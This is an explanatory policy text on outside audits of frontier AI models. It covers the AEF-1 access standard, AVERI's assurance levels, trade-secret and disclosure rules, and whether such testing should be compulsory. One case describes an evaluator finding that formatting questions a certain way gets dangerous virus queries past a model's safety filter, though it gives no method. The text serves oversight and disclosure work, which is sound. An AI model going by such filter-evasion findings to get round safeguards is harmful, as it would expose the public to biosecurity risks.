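Contracts and laws that call for an "independent" audit with "appropriate" access need definitions of those words, and evaluators have started to write them. Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for outside evaluations, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio, RAND, AVERI and the Princeton team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard among the forum's founders, and notes that the European AI Office has endorsed AEF-1's main provisions.

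AEF-1 covers independence as well as access. Under it, evaluators should get "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", so the access they need depends on the claim they make. An evaluator who reports only that a chatbot gives wrong medical advice may need only an account, while one who reports that a model has no hidden abilities needs much more. But the wording leaves evaluators and developers to argue about what is sufficient in each case.

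The standard has no legal force, so it depends on evaluators refusing work that doesn't meet it. A developer could get around METR alone by hiring another evaluator, but if every respected evaluator insisted on the standard, the developer would have to accept the conditions or use a firm whose approval carried little weight. A shared standard can also save both sides time, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that it would shorten the negotiations that take up developers' staff time.

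In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), AVERI proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence a reader can have in the conclusion. They are separate from the levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator receives.

At the first level, "limited assurance", auditors typically spend a few weeks on one system. They have API access to several versions and receive a little non-public information. The second level takes months or longer and also covers the company's practices. Auditors get grey-box access and can remove all safeguards, read unredacted safety documents, see samples of training logs and interview staff in several departments. The highest level requires continuous checks that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditors.

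These labels could make vague promises easier to compare. METR's ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, for example, would be at the short end of the first level. The White House Accord doesn't specify a level, so a company could satisfy it by hiring an external auditor for either a two-week test or a year-long audit.

Standards for enclaves and similar methods are at an earlier stage. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement in March between OpenMined and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre within NIST. The partners will use OpenMined's PySyft software to study ways to evaluate AI when the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential. Under this type of agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but not money. The results will feed into voluntary standards, so developers will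 not have to use enclaves, but a government standard could still reduce some of the legal work and code review.

### When the developer calls a flaw a trade secret

An outside evaluator is testing the filter that stops a model from answering dangerous questions about viruses. Formatting the questions a certain way gets nearly all of them past it. The weakness comes from the filter's design, which the company regards as a trade secret. The company asks the evaluator to publish nothing.

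The finding has three parts: the filter fails, a trick defeats it, and a design choice explains why. The design choice is plausibly a trade secret, which in both US and EU law means roughly information that is valuable because others don't know it and that the company has tried to keep secret. The trick should also stay private until the company has fixed the filter, but for safety reasons, as the guidance on reporting dangerous tests recommends. Knowing that the filter fails helps competitors very little and matters a good deal to the public, so an evaluator could publish that fact with the failure rate and leave out the rest.

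Whether the evaluator is allowed to do so depends on which rules apply.

| Rules | Who else learns of the flaw | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | The company, if the evaluator reports it | Everything, if the evaluator risks a ban or a lawsuit |
| Proposed safe harbour | The company | The flaw, usually after 90 days |
| Non-disclosure agreement with a veto | The company | Whatever the company approves |
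| EU code, model on the market | The company and probably the AI Office | The failure, normally within 30 business days |
| Article 92 evaluation | The Commission | Nothing by default |
| SB 53 | The company | A summary, with a note of any redaction |
| White House Accord | The company's board committee | Nothing by default |

A non-disclosure agreement is often stricter than trade-secret law. It can cover everything the evaluator learned during the test, whether or not a competitor would want it, so publishing information that isn't a trade secret could still breach the agreement. Evaluators should therefore negotiate the right to publish before the test. A contract could allow the evaluator to state, without the company's approval, whether the tests found a serious problem and whether the company had fixed it.

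In California, the company would have to summarise its risk assessment before release. It could redact the filter's design but would have to mark the redaction. It couldn't claim that its safeguards had held up in outside tests, because that would be misleading, but a vague summary that left out the failure might still satisfy the law. The company normally wouldn't have to report a weakness found in a planned test as an incident, because that duty mostly covers actual harm and loss of control. The law protects whistleblowers on the company's staff, but not outside evaluators.

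The Commission could do more about the flaw than anyone else. In an emergency, it can order interim measures before opening a case, including keeping the model off the market. If it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can require the company to justify each confidentiality claim and supply a shareable version of each document. It can also release confidential information if there is "an overriding interest in its disclosure". The company has a week to object, and if it does, the Commission must wait at least another week after its decision before releasing the information. The public could learn of the flaw about two weeks after the Commission decided that it should. But the Commission is not required to do this, and the procedure covers only information gathered for a case.

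Evaluators who find a flaw also have to decide whom to tell. At a workshop described by Stanford HAI, Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that a flaw in a model also affects every business that has built a product on it through the API. AI has no settled procedure for warning these businesses, although the software industry has had one for years. If the evaluator tells only the developer, a hospital that uses the model may keep relying on a filter that doesn't work.

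### Whether access should be compulsory

Voluntary access works best when both sides expect to benefit. A developer gains from learning about a flaw in its filter before criminals find it, so it has good reason to invite testers and give them what they need. It has much less reason to invite a test that might delay a profitable release. A developer that knows its model is risky may be the least willing to have it tested, and a voluntary system allows it to refuse.

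A company that waits 20 business days for an evaluation loses a month of sales if its competitor doesn't wait. A law that applies to both removes this disadvantage. It can also free evaluators from worrying about whether they will be invited back. METR depends on developers' goodwill for access, whereas an expert appointed by the European Commission gets access whether or not the company liked the last report.

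One argument for voluntary access is its speed. The six companies in the accord promised to hire auditors within about three months of signing, while most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. A law written in 2024 might also have demanded kinds of access that no longer suit the models of 2026. The EU has partly solved this problem by keeping its AI Act general and putting the details in a regulation and a code that are easier to change.

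How much an evaluation finds can also depend on the developer's cooperation. Anthropic's staff, for instance, thought they could have helped their outside auditors find more. A company under legal compulsion may hand over only what the law demands. The EU's rules forbid technical obstacles that would seriously impede an evaluation, but no rule can make an engineer volunteer an odd result.

There may also be too few people to do the work. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They had assumed that the strictest duties would fall on 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the Act's computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. A team that spends 20 business days on each evaluation can do about 12 a year. Fifteen companies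 each releasing four models a year would need five teams, and 300 models a year would need 25. If the law required more audits than competent evaluators could do, companies would end up buying certificates from incompetent ones.

This is an argument for a narrow duty rather than none. Governments could require outside testing only for the few most capable models, where a missed danger would do the most harm, and keep testing voluntary for the rest. Few governments have done even that. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions and found that 90 relied on self-assessment, while only 30 allowed for an independent third party. Independent checks were most common in financial supervision and data protection, where regulators already had the power to demand them.

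Compulsory access also doesn't guarantee that the public learns anything. The Commission can demand a company's weights under Article 92 without publishing what it finds, even though an unpaid researcher with an ordinary account is free to publish all their findings. A legislature that wants the public to be able to judge these models has to write a separate disclosure rule. It could require every mandatory evaluation to end in a short public statement of which version the evaluators tested, what level of access they had, whether serious flaws remained and what the company had asked to remove.
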